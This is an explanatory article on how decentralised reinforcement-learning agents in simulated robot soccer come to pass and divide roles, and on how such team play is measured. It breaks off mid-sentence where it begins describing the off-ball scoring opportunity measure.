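# Team play among decentralised learning agents in simulated robot soccer, and how it is measured

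## Simulated robot soccer and what "decentralised" means in it

Simulated robot soccer is a computer version of football in which programs control the players. Each side has between two and eleven players, and goals are rare. Researchers have used the game as a test problem since the 1990s, when the international robot competition RoboCup began. The RoboCup community hopes to beat a human football team by 2050. For a long time, people wrote the tactics by hand as decision trees covering each kind of situation. Reinforcement learning replaces those rules with trial and error. A program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward.

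Teams trained this way sometimes pass, spread out and divide roles, although they receive no reward for passing and the players send each other no messages. Their developers usually call them decentralised, but a team can play in a decentralised way after quite centralised training, so how surprising the passing should be depends on what the developers mean by the term.

### The simulators

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) introduces a two-a-side game built in MuJoCo, a general-purpose physics engine. Its players have very simple bodies, each a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), by much the same DeepMind group, replaces the sphere with a humanoid that has 56 degrees of freedom and must learn to run and get up before it can play.

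RoboCup 2D is much older and closer to a full match. A central server simulates the ball and 22 players. Each player is a separate client program that sends one command every 100 milliseconds, based on its own limited view of the pitch. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this system to modern learning software and uses HELIOS-base, a team that follows hand-written rules, as the opponent.

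Isaac Gym runs thousands of games at once on a graphics card. *MARLadona* (Li, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) used it to train cylinder-shaped players that choose a walking velocity and a kick velocity. Training used one consumer graphics card and games of at most three a side. The same players then played games of up to eleven a side.

A fourth simulator, Google Research Football, is closer to a video game. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) used it among other test games in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*.

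These environments differ in how much a player has to learn in order to pass. In Google Research Football, "long pass" is a single action the player can choose. In one of the two action sets that Qin and colleagues offer, the player picks a type of pass and hand-written code picks the receiver and the target point, so part of the cooperation is programmed rather than learned. In the MuJoCo games, a player has to produce a pass from pushes and twists, so a pass there is better evidence that something was learned.

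### One time step for one player

In the 2019 game, each player receives a list of 93 numbers every 0.05 seconds. The list gives the player's own position, velocity and accelerometer readings, the positions of the ball, goals and corners relative to the player, and the position, orientation and velocity of its teammate and both opponents. The player's policy, a neural network that turns observations into actions, converts the list into a probability distribution over three quantities, one to push the body forwards or backwards, one to twist it about the vertical axis and one to make it jump. The program draws an action from that distribution. There is no kick command, so a player kicks by spinning hard enough to hit the ball with its arms. All four players act at the same moment, and the physics engine then advances the simulation.

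A match lasts at most 45 seconds and ends with the first goal, so a player makes up to 900 decisions but receives a reward for scoring or conceding at most once. A beginner that moves at random will hardly ever score. Liu and colleagues therefore added two shaping rewards, which are frequent extra rewards that guide learning. One is for the player's own speed towards the ball and the other is for the ball's speed towards the opposing goal. Neither depends on the teammate. One of the early rewards in MARLadona does, because a player is rewarded for running at the ball only while nobody on its team has it, which already discourages crowding a teammate. Li and colleagues removed these early rewards once the team was winning 75 per cent of its training games.

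The standard model of all this is the Markov game. It consists of a state $s_t$ (everything about the match at step $t$), an observation for each player $i$, an action $a_t^i$ for each player, a reward $r_t^i$ for each player, and a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and everybody's actions. Player $i$ learns a policy $\pi^i$ that makes its expected return as large as possible:

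$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_t^i\Big]$$

The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. The discount $\gamma$ lies just below 1. If it were 0.99, a goal ten seconds away in the 2019 game (200 steps) would count for about 13 per cent of a goal now. This matters for passing, because any reward from a pass tends to come seconds later.

The expectation is over every player's behaviour, including the teammate's, so a player's best policy depends on how the others play.

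### Three things the word covers

All these systems have decentralised execution, meaning that during a match each player chooses its action from its own observations and no central controller moves the team. How much this restricts the players depends on what they observe. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if every player observes the full state, a team plan is trivial to split up, because each player can work out the joint action and carry out its own part. With partial views, the computation needed to solve the problem exactly grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case, whereas the problem for a single controller with full information can be solved in polynomial time. Several soccer simulators come close to full observation. Li and colleagues, for example, describe theirs as a game of perfect information,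 with every player's state available without delay.

Another sense concerns training, and specifically the critic. Many learning methods use two networks: the policy, and a critic that estimates the return to expect from the present situation. The advantage $A$ of an action is how much better things went than the critic had predicted. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, but limits how far a single update can go. With $r$ as the new probability of an action divided by the old one, it maximises

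$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, then once an update has made a good action 20 per cent more likely, pushing further gains nothing.

Independent PPO (IPPO) gives the critic only what the player itself observes, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic, which is given a view of the whole game. The critic is not used after training, so both kinds of team play their matches under the same conditions. Theory gives little reason to think that players trained without a centralised critic learn to cooperate at a disadvantage. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a centralised critic is not strictly better, and Amato summarises later work as finding the two kinds of critic equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often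 similar in practice.

The last sense of "decentralised" is that each player has its own network. Under parameter sharing, all players on a team instead use copies of one network, which is trained on all their experience. The copies can still behave differently, because a player beside the ball receives different inputs from a player on the wing. Qin and colleagues also give the network a number identifying the player, so that it can in principle learn a separate role for each one. The humanoids of 2021 get no such number and have to divide up the roles based on their positions.

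Amato counts parameter sharing as centralised training, because players that learned separately could not share a network. By that standard, independent PPO (IPPO) with a shared network is also centralised training, despite its name. He also notes that the usual label, centralised training with decentralised execution, has "never been formally defined", which partly explains why the labels in the literature describe the systems so poorly.

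| System | Acts on own observations | Centralised critic | Networks within a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2019), spheres | Yes | No | Different learners, drawn from a population of 32 |
| Liu and colleagues (2021), humanoids | Yes | No | Two clones of one policy, from a population of 16 |
| Li and colleagues, MARLadona | Yes | In name: same inputs as the policy, without the noise | One shared policy |
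| Qin and colleagues, MAPPO | Yes, limited view (97 numbers) | Yes, full state (136 numbers) | One shared policy |
| Qin and colleagues, IPPO | Yes, limited view (97 numbers) | No | One shared policy |
| Yu and colleagues, Google Research Football | Yes, but these contain the full state | Makes no difference | One shared policy |

Li and colleagues describe MARLadona's training as centralised, but its critic learns from the same observations as the policy, apart from a little random noise added to the policy's copy. The method is therefore essentially IPPO with a shared network. Yu and colleagues note that MAPPO and IPPO likewise coincide in Google Research Football, because each player already observes everything.

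Only the 2019 system is decentralised in all three senses, and even it has a central element. Its 32 learners train separately, but an outer procedure compares their results. If a learner's expected win rate against another falls below 47 per cent, the procedure can replace its network and settings with the stronger learner's, slightly altering the settings. Amato's definition of centralised training covers any coordination during learning that is unavailable during play, so read strictly, it would probably cover this procedure too.

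The systems also differ in whom the players train against, which is a separate question from the three senses of "decentralised". In self-play, a team trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. MARLadona keeps up to eight earlier policies as opponents and gives all players on the opposing side the same one, because mixing policies might spoil their cooperation. The 2019 system instead draws all four players in each match at random from its population, so a learner keeps meeting unfamiliar teammates.

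### Playing without messages

None of the teams in the table has explicit communication, meaning a channel through which players send one another messages. This is a smaller handicap than it sounds, because physical robots need radio partly to learn things that a simulator provides directly. *B-Human '26* (2026) describes a team of real RoboCup robots that coordinate entirely by wireless network, within a league limit of 12,000 messages per team per match, and play better with fresh data from teammates. In the 2019 game, by contrast, the simulator gives each player its teammate's position and velocity twenty times a second.

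The humanoids receive somewhat less information. They get the positions of a teammate's hands, feet and pelvis, but not its observations or the action it is about to take. They can still react to its movement. In one recorded passing move, the receiver turns to run upfield before its teammate has kicked the ball. If the passer's policy responds to that turn, the turn works as a signal, though nobody designed it as one. RoboCup 2D provides even less information. When a client program has no valid estimate of another player's position, the learning policy receives zeros instead.

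"No communication" means that players cannot send each other plans in words or codes during the match. They can still use anything they pick up by watching, as well as any conventions they settled on during training. Two clones of one policy may share many such conventions.

### What team play would have to be

Team play can be defined as play in which players adjust to one another and, as a result, the team does better than their individual skills explain. This is easier to test than the definition of coordination in *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Reis, 2022), working in harmony in a group, which is fine as a description but doesn't help decide disputed cases. A player could react to its teammate and gain nothing, and two players could win most of their matches because each is quick and shoots straight, with neither taking any account of the other. Individual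 skill is the main rival explanation whenever a learned team plays well.

Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, faced the same problem in a simpler game, where two predators chase two prey on a small grid. One predator can catch prey alone, so the game permits teamwork without requiring it. (Soccer is like this too, since a good enough dribbler needs no one.) They argue that faster captures alone do not show coordination, and they ask whether "the pair beats its parts". Write $C(A,B)$ for the captures per step of the trained pair, and $R$ for a predator that moves at random. The measure is

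$$\big[C(A,B)-C(R,R)\big]-\big[C(A,R)-C(R,R)\big]-\big[C(B,R)-C(R,R)\big]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, $A$ with a random partner makes 0.06, and $B$ with a random partner makes 0.05. If $A$ and $B$ hunt side by side but ignore each other, they should make 0.09, and the measure is 0.07 − 0.04 − 0.03 = 0. If they made 0.12, the measure would be 0.03, which their individual skills don't account for.

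Atif and colleagues count predators as coordinated only if they also catch prey together, or flank it, more often than random predators do. Flanking alone would not be enough, since hunters that each follow a simple rule can surround their prey without taking account of one another. By this standard, predators that learned a joint table of values for the pair coordinated no more than predators that learned independently. The game is tiny compared with soccer, but this result is consistent with the results on critics.

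The subtraction does not carry over to soccer unchanged. There is only one ball, so two good players who ignore each other get in each other's way and their skills do not add up. A pair that had learned only to keep clear of each other might score no better than zero. A random teammate can also do harm by blocking a shot or knocking the ball into its own goal, and the gap between it and a trained partner then reflects both that harm and the trained partner's help.

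## Why independent learners can come to pass the ball, and why they may not

A player can learn to pass without any reward for passing. If a teammate tends to run into open space, sending the ball there leads to more goals, and the player can learn this by trial and error, just as it learns how the ball rolls. But the teammate is learning too, and it gains little from running into space until somebody passes.

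### The teammate as part of the surroundings

In independent learning, each player learns from its own experience and treats the other players as part of its surroundings. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares independent learners with joint-action learners, which see what their partners do and estimate a value for every combination of actions. Independent learners store far fewer values. In an example from *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012), there are seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners need 42 values per state between them, while joint-action learning needs $6^7$, or about 280,000.

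Suppose for the moment that everyone except player $i$ keeps a fixed policy. Player $i$ still maximises its expected return $J^i$, but from its point of view the next state now depends only on the current state and its own action, with probability

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a^i)=\sum_{a^{-i}} P(s'\mid s,a^i,a^{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi^j(a^j\mid s)$$

The sum is over the other players' possible joint actions ($a^{-i}$), each weighted by its probability under their policies. The expected reward averages over their actions in the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that this reduction to a single-player problem is exact as long as the other players' policies stay fixed, and that the best policy in the reduced problem is the best response to those policies.

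Teammates, like the opponents and the physics of the ball, therefore affect the objective only through $P_i$ and that average. No term in the objective rewards the player for helping them. But if $P_i$ includes a teammate who runs upfield, passing to that teammate can raise $J^i$, and learning then makes the player more likely to pass. Under parameter sharing, the teammates in $P_i$ are copies of the learner's own network, so every update to the player also changes $P_i$.

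### Passing pays only if somebody runs

Take an invented example. One attacker has the ball and can dribble or pass. The other can chase the ball or run into space. Both receive the same reward if the attack ends in a goal, and the chances of that are:

| | Teammate chases | Teammate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier dribbles | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Carrier passes | 0.02 | 0.25 |

If the teammate runs a fraction $q$ of the time, dribbling scores with probability $0.10-0.02q$ and passing with probability $0.02+0.23q$. Passing is better only if $q$ exceeds 0.32. By the same calculation, running is better for the teammate only if the carrier passes more than 8 per cent of the time.

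The example has two stable outcomes, pass-and-run and dribble-and-chase. At dribble-and-chase, the chance of a goal falls from 0.10 to 0.02 if only the carrier switches to passing, and to 0.08 if only the teammate switches to running. Neither player can do better by changing its own action, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium, but the pair scores less than half as often as it would with pass-and-run.

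What the players learn depends on how they behave at the start. If both choose at random, the teammate runs half the time. Passing then yields 0.135 and dribbling 0.09, so the pair should move towards passing. If earlier training has left the teammate chasing the ball 90 per cent of the time, passing yields 0.043 and dribbling 0.098, so the carrier learns to pass less. Once it passes less than 8 per cent of the time, the teammate does better by continuing to chase.

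Garrido-Merchán proves that in games with a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but other equilibria can be worse by any amount. Claus and Boutilier argued that in simple repeated games with a common reward, independent learners and joint-action learners both almost surely settle on some equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, provided that they keep trying every action while experimenting less and less. Joint-action learners also see their partner's actions, but this didn't help them much, because they still judged each of their own actions by its average value over what the partner might do.

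Averaging does the most damage when cooperation is risky. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, two players choose among three actions. If both choose A they earn 11, if both choose B they earn 7, and if both choose C they earn 5, but if one chooses A and the other B, they lose 30. Against a partner who picks at random, A averages −6.33, B −5.67 and C 1.67, so the action that could earn the most looks the worst. When Matignon and colleagues ran plain independent Q-learning (which keeps a running estimate of each action's value) in this game, it found the best pair of actions in 16 per cent of trials, even with the exploration schedule tuned for it. In a related game, the success rate ranged from 0 to 97 per cent, depending only on how quickly exploration faded.

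Passing resembles A, in that its value ranges from 0.02 to 0.25 depending on what the teammate does, while the value of dribbling stays between 0.08 and 0.10. One remedy is for the learner to be optimistic and ignore bad results, on the assumption that its partner was probably experimenting. In Matignon and colleagues' tests, an optimistic method solved the climbing game every time, but its success rate fell to 7 per cent when they made one of the rewards random. Scoring in soccer is partly luck, so an optimistic player would presumably overrate any poor shot that once went in.

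### How far the convergence theorems reach

Recent theory gives stronger guarantees, though for games unlike soccer. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, prove that decentralised learners converge to a near-Nash equilibrium in weakly acyclic games. In these games, which include games with one shared reward, some sequence of single-player improvements leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. The learners keep their policies fixed during each long batch of play and revise them only between batches, so the problem each one faces does not change while it gathers data.

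The theorem requires a finite set of states, players who observe the state, and large enough batches. Soccer positions and velocities are continuous, and the players in RoboCup 2D see only part of the pitch. A match is also not a shared-reward game, since the opponents want the opposite result. Even with the opponents held fixed, teammates do not have exactly the same goal if each earns an individual reward for approaching the ball. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict, Martucci and colleagues found that smaller policy updates made cooperation more likely under some payoffs and defection more likely under others.

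Other theorems from 2026 replace these conditions with ones that suit soccer no better. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) does not require a shared or nearly shared objective, but it assumes that each player's state evolves independently of the others' actions. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) allows players to see only part of the state, but also assumes separate dynamics for each player. Soccer does not meet this assumption, because all players act on one ball and a pass is useful because one player's action changes another's situation. For general Markov games, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) describes the link between independent learning and equilibria as much less understood than in one-shot games, and cites hardness results.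 So theory shows that learned passing is possible but does not predict whether a given training run will produce it.

### Changing teammates and shared credit

The formula for $P_i$ holds only while the other policies stay fixed, and in training they change constantly. In the example, a carrier that learned while its teammate ran 10 per cent of the time will value a pass at about 0.04. If the teammate now runs half the time, the true value is 0.135, but the carrier has to learn this by passing, and its low estimate makes it less likely to pass. According to Garrido-Merchán, a centralised critic can avoid averaging the values of old and new teammates, but the joint policy it evaluates keeps changing.

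Exploration also adds noise. If each of ten teammates acts at random 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them does so in about 40 per cent of steps. A pass can then fail because the receiver was acting at random, and the passer cannot tell that this was the reason.

How much this harms performance in soccer is uncertain. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in a 2 Versus 2 Free-Kick Task*, Catacora Ocana, Riccio and colleagues trained two simulated humanoid robots to score from a free kick against two defenders with hand-written rules. Independent learners sharing one network found a perfect scoring solution in 20 per cent of runs, while a single policy controlling both attackers did so in 60 per cent. Changing surroundings could explain the gap, but the single policy also learned from a summed team reward, so the comparison does not isolate their effect. In the predator-prey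 game described earlier, learning joint values gave no such benefit.

When a team scores, a shared reward goes equally to the passer, the runner and a defender who stood still. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) reports that agents achieved less with a shared reward than with individual ones, probably because the shared reward was a noisier signal of whose actions had earned it. Rewarding only the scorer would make the signal clearer but would remove the passer's reason to pass.

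In the example, if the carrier passes 10 per cent of the time, an attack scores with probability 0.097 when the teammate runs and 0.092 when it chases. This difference is small relative to the noise, and the teammate would need roughly 27,000 attacks of each kind before the difference reached twice its standard error. A fast simulator can supply that many attacks, but the carrier may have stopped passing by then.

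Difference rewards are one way to divide the credit. Each player's reward is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if that player had taken some default action. With dribbling and chasing as the defaults, the rewards for pass-and-run are 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17 for the passer and 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 for the runner. These add up to 0.40, although the pair has gained only 0.15 over dribble-and-chase, because each player receives credit for nearly the whole joint effect. The Shapley value averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join in. It gives the passer 0.045 and the runner 0.105, which add up to 0.15.

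However, clearer credit does not remove the bad outcome. A carrier who passes to a chaser still earns 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that difference rewards do not change which outcomes of a shared-reward game are stable when nobody randomises.

### What shaping rewards change

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when adding a shaping reward is harmless. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward

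$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discounted sum of these added rewards over a match telescopes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided that $\Phi$ is zero at the end. This sum depends only on the starting position, so every behaviour receives the same total and the best policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the problem, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best.

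*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the result to several players, proving that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria. Both stable outcomes in the example would therefore remain stable. Shaping can still affect which of them the players reach, because it changes what they do early in training.

A reward for speed towards the ball does not have this form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player receives 0.01 for each metre it closes on a stationary ball, with a discount of 0.99 per step of 0.05 seconds. From 20 metres away, it can collect about 0.20 by running to the ball at once. If it first holds a wide position for ten seconds, discounting cuts the 0.20 to about 0.03. The potential-based version, with $\Phi$ equal to −0.01 times the distance, gives the player 0.002 for every step it spends 20 metres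 away, which exactly makes up the loss.

Without that compensation, a player loses 0.17 by holding a wide position, as a receiver must, which is more than the 0.15 the pair would gain by moving from dribble-and-chase to pass-and-run. A player also earns a reward for speed when it chases a ball that keeps rolling away, even if it gets no closer. Since every player earns this reward whatever its teammates do, they all converge on the ball, which keeps $q$ low and makes passing seem a poor choice.

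Developers have dealt with this in several ways. Liu and colleagues let the weights of the shaping rewards evolve during training. MARLadona rewards runs at the ball only while no teammate has it. This rule also lacks the guarantee, because it depends on what other players do, but it means a player gives up less reward by holding a wide position. Catacora Ocana and colleagues went further and rewarded an attacker directly for moving the ball closer to its teammate, so passing in their free-kick task is weak evidence that cooperation can arise unprompted.

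### How better opponents can make passing pay

Shaping rewards can push players towards chasing, and opponents can push them the other way. Return to the example and suppose that the defenders improve, so that dribbling now scores with probability 0.04 if the teammate chases and 0.03 if it runs, while the figures for passing stay the same. Passing is now better when

$$0.02+0.23q > 0.04-0.01q$$

so the threshold falls from 32 per cent to about 8 per cent. A teammate that runs 10 per cent of the time, which earlier made passing a clear mistake (0.043 against 0.098), now makes it slightly the better choice (0.043 against 0.039). The teammate has not changed at all. As the carrier begins to pass, running pays more, and the pair can move to pass-and-run without either player making a sacrifice.

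This idea, which gives Liu and colleagues' 2019 paper *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* its title, assumes that better defending hurts dribbling more than passing. If the chances from passing also fell by half, the threshold would be 24 per cent, still lower than at the start. If they fell to a fifth, it would be 64 per cent, and competition would have made cooperation harder to learn.

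The assumption is most plausible when the defenders have mainly learned to get to the ball quickly, because they stop dribblers but leave receivers free. It is much less plausible once they learn to mark receivers or cut off passes. Competition might therefore help a team to start passing and later make its passing harder to sustain. Competition also does not always encourage complex behaviour. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, agents that could attack one another kept further apart and achieved less.

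A fixed opponent creates this pressure only if it is already good at stopping dribblers. Against a weak opponent, dribbling still scores with probability 0.10, and a pair that has settled on dribble-and-chase has no incentive to change.

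## Records of play during training: from chasing the ball to passing

Theory leaves open whether a particular training run will end in passing. One way to find out is to save copies of the players at intervals during training, let each copy play matches, and count what happens. Liu and colleagues did this for sphere players in 2019 and for humanoids in 2021. In both records, the players first run at the ball together and later spread out and pass over longer distances. It is less clear how much of this change comes from players adjusting to one another, because several of the counts would also change if the players only learned to kick harder or keep out of each other's way.

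### Population-based training

Besides its own networks, each of the 32 learners in the 2019 system had its own settings, such as the learning rate. In the fullest version, the settings also included a weight $\alpha_j$ and a discount $\gamma_j$ for each of four rewards: scoring, conceding and the two shaping rewards, for running at the ball and for moving it towards goal. Each learner tried to maximise

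$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j}\alpha_j\sum_t \gamma_j^{\,t}\, r_{j,t}\Big]$$

where $r_{j,t}$ is reward $j$ at step $t$. Training repeated the following steps.

1. The program drew four learners at random from the 32, split them into two teams and played a match.
2. Each learner used its stored experience to update its networks so as to raise its own $J$.
3. The program updated the learners' Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A learner rated $r_i$ should win against one rated $r_j$ with probability $1/(1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400})$, and after each match its rating moved by 0.1 times the difference between the actual and the expected result. (For teams, the program used the average of the two players' ratings.) A win over an equal team added only 0.05 points, since luck plays a large part in any one match.
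4. Once a learner had processed 2 billion frames of experience, and then after every further 400 million, the program compared it with another learner picked at random. If its expected win rate was below 47 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 points, it received a copy of the stronger learner's networks.
5. For each setting, a coin toss decided whether the weaker learner kept its own value or took the stronger learner's. Each setting then had a 10 per cent chance of a random change on a scale of 20 per cent.
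6. The altered learner stopped learning until fresh matches had refilled its store of experience.

The shaping rewards count towards $J$ but not towards the rating, which depends only on match results. A learner that puts too much weight on running at the ball can collect plenty of reward and still lose. A stronger learner's networks and some of its settings then replace its own, so the population can move away from a harmful shaping reward without anyone adjusting it by hand. In the previous section's invented example, cutting the chasing weight to a tenth would reduce what a player gives up by holding a wide position from 0.17 to about 0.017, well below the 0.15 the pair could gain from pass-and-run.

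Since teammates change with every match, a learner raises its rating by making almost any team stronger. Coordination that works only between two particular learners would help little, because they rarely play together. But speed and accurate shooting also help any team, so this selection does not specifically favour cooperation.

The weight on the reward for running at the ball fell quickly relative to the others. The weight on conceding a goal shrank towards zero and rose again late in training, so the learners concentrated on scoring before they gave much weight to defending. The discounts also diverged, as the learners came to look further ahead for goals and for movement of the ball towards goal, but only a short way ahead for the reward for running at the ball.

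A setting can also spread just because it belonged to a learner with a strong network. Liu and colleagues repeated one experiment with three training seeds to check for this. The critic's learning rate and the bonus for random behaviour changed in much the same way each time, which suggests that these two settings affected results.

### What the sphere players did

The players' speed towards the ball rose steeply at first and then declined. Liu and colleagues also logged the share of time teammates spent at least 5 metres apart. It fell early on, as both players went for the ball, and later recovered.

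The researchers counted a pass whenever two players of the same team kicked the ball one after the other, and an interception whenever the next kick came from an opponent. Both counts stayed flat throughout training. Passes of more than 10 metres, however, became much more common and ended up as frequent as interceptions over the same distance, which stayed flat. Since the total number of passes did not rise, shorter passes must have become rarer. Many of the early short passes were probably two teammates crowded around the ball, both kicking at it.

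The players' later return to spreading out is, on its own, weak evidence of cooperation. Two points chosen independently at random on the 24 by 18 metre test pitch lie at least 5 metres apart about 85 per cent of the time, and the matches started from random positions, so a pair that ignored both the ball and each other would look very well spread. The early crowding shows that both players had learned to chase the ball, and the later recovery brings their spread back towards its initial level.

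The spherical players cannot have kept apart to avoid collisions, because Liu and colleagues had switched off contact between players, so teammates could run through each other. Teammates could still spoil each other's kicks, and a player might keep its distance for that reason alone.

The long passes are better evidence of cooperation. The shaping reward for the ball's speed towards goal favours a hard kick upfield whoever reaches the ball, so kicks should get longer even without cooperation. But long interceptions should then have become more common too, and they did not. As a rough baseline, if a long kick were equally likely to reach any of the other three players, two of whom are opponents, there would be one long pass for every two long interceptions. The trained players reached a ratio of one to one.

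A teammate that always ran upfield when its partner had the ball would collect many blind clearances, even though only the runner was adjusting to its partner. The match record cannot rule this out, so Liu and colleagues also ran tests in which they moved the teammate.

The videos show a recurring move in which one player crosses the ball from the sideline to a teammate in the centre, who often seems to change direction in time to receive it. The clips show that the players can make this pass, but not how often they do.

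### Three stages for the humanoids

Because the humanoids had to learn to stand and run before they could play, Liu and colleagues trained them in three stages.

The first stage taught movement. The group took about an hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of people acting out football scenes and cut them into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds. They trained a separate policy to imitate each snippet, then trained a single network to reproduce what all these policies did. This network takes the state of the body and a list of 60 numbers, called a "motor intention", and outputs the joint movements. It stayed fixed during the later stages, in which the players learned only which intentions to send it. Random intentions produce roughly human movement, so an untrained player explores by stumbling about rather than twitching.

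In the second stage, single players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling after one, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant fixed target within a few seconds. The group picked the best player for each drill and trained another network to imitate that player without seeing the target. The result, which they call a drill prior, is a general tendency to dribble or to kick.

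The third stage was the two-a-side game between pairs of clones drawn from the population of 16. The learners maximised their rewards minus a penalty for straying from the drills:

$$J' = J - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\Big(\pi \,\Big\|\, \sum_{i=1}^{4}\beta_i\mu^i\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the player's policy, $\mu^i$ are the four drill priors and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Because the policy is compared with a mixture of the priors, a player that behaves like any one of them is penalised little for differing from the other three. Population-based training adjusted $\lambda$, the mixture weights $\beta_i$, and the reward weights and discounts. This time the program replaced the weakest learner with a copy of another learner chosen at random. It measured strength by Nash averaging, which weights opponents by how often they are chosen at an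 equilibrium of a game in which each side picks whom to field.

No drill involved a teammate, and the group ignored the interactions between people in the motion recordings, so the players entered the third stage without any practice at playing together. They could already kick a ball to a chosen place, as a pass requires, but they still had to learn when to kick it towards a teammate and where that teammate should be.

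### Two phases of play

The third stage ran for 80 billion steps, or about 76 years of simulated play, and took six weeks. Liu and colleagues saved copies of the players during this stage. Each copy played 100 matches of 90 seconds against a fixed set of 13 opponents that were not part of the training. The published figures are averages for the three highest-rated players in a population. The error bars show variation between matches, but not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

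| Statistic | What it measures | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Share of falls from which the player recovers | 80 per cent after six hours |
| Possession | Share of time in which the team touched the ball last | Rises fast, then improves for at least a week |
| Spread | Share of time in which teammates are at least 5 m apart | Falls on the first day, rises slightly after a week |
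| Division of labour | How rarely both players are near the ball when one is | Falls on the first day, then passes 0.85 |
| Pass frequency | Share of ball touches that are passes of 5 m or more | Reaches 6 per cent |
| Pass range | Share of passes that travel 10 m or more | Under 20 per cent after a day, about 40 per cent at the end |
| Receiver's scoring opportunity | How promising the receiver's position is | Rises after the first day |

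Training entered a new phase after about 24 hours, or 1.5 billion steps. Until then, the players learned to run, get up and win the ball, and both usually went for it. Afterwards, one tended to go for the ball while the other turned and headed upfield. The opponents stayed the same throughout, so the changes must come from the learners.

Division of labour is the statistic that fits this description most closely. Its formula is

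$$1-\frac{P(\text{both teammates within 2 m of the ball})}{P(\text{at least one within 2 m of the ball})}$$

Suppose at least one player is near the ball half the time and both are there 7.5 per cent of the time. The value is then 1 − 0.075/0.5 = 0.85. (The paper also describes the statistic as the share of all time steps in which exactly one player is near the ball. That would be 0.425 in this example, so the description and the formula do not match.)

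Two players who took no notice of each other could reach a value of 0.85. The formula gives that result if each is near the ball 26 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If they are independent but at least one of them is near the ball 80 per cent of the time, it gives only 0.62. Liu and colleagues report that the share of time with somebody near the ball stayed high while crowding fell, so the trained players probably did better than chance. But comparing the 0.85 with chance requires knowing that share as well.

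The rewards also helped keep teammates apart. In 2021, unlike in 2019, only the teammate nearest the ball earned a reward for running at it, so the other player had less reason to join in. Players could also physically collide in 2021, so a second player beside the ball risked tripping its partner, and both would then have to get up. A player may therefore stay away from the ball without planning to receive it. A teammate lying on the ground at the far end of the pitch would also push the division-of-labour statistic towards 1.

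The 6 per cent pass frequency is a share of touches, most of which presumably come from dribbling, so it can rise without the team passing more often. If a team makes 6 passes in 100 touches and then learns to dribble with half as many touches, its pass frequency rises to 11 per cent. The number of long passes per match does not have this problem, and it also kept growing for at least two weeks.

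### When a pass is an accident

Liu and colleagues counted consecutive touches by two teammates as a pass if no goal came between them. The definition does not require the first player to have meant the ball for the second. The minimum distance of 5 metres excludes most scrambles, but not deflections or clearances that a teammate happens to reach.

A later experiment shows that the unfiltered count can be very misleading. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025) trained teams of three disc-shaped players on a flat pitch using different learning methods. They logged how often possession moved between teammates, assuming that frequent changes might indicate passing. The weakest of the three learned teams had an extremely high count. Videos showed all of its players chasing the ball in a pack while it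 bounced from one to another. This team had never trained against a competent opponent.

The same study measured the average distance between teammates. The team trained with PPO was the most spread out, but mainly because one player stayed back as a goalkeeper while the attackers bunched around the ball. For example, two attackers 2 metres apart and a goalkeeper 30 metres from both would have an average distance of about 21 metres, compared with 15 metres for three players in an equilateral triangle with 15-metre sides. The players also received a reward for distance from their teammates, so some spreading was to be expected. The strongest team's players shared their observations during matches, so that team is not evidence about decentralised play.

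### Off-ball scoring opportunity

Neither distance nor pass counts tell us whether a player has run somewhere useful. For this, Liu and colleagues borrowed a measure from the analysis of professional football, off-ball scoring opportunity (OBSO). For a place $x$ on the pitch and a player without the ball, it is roughly

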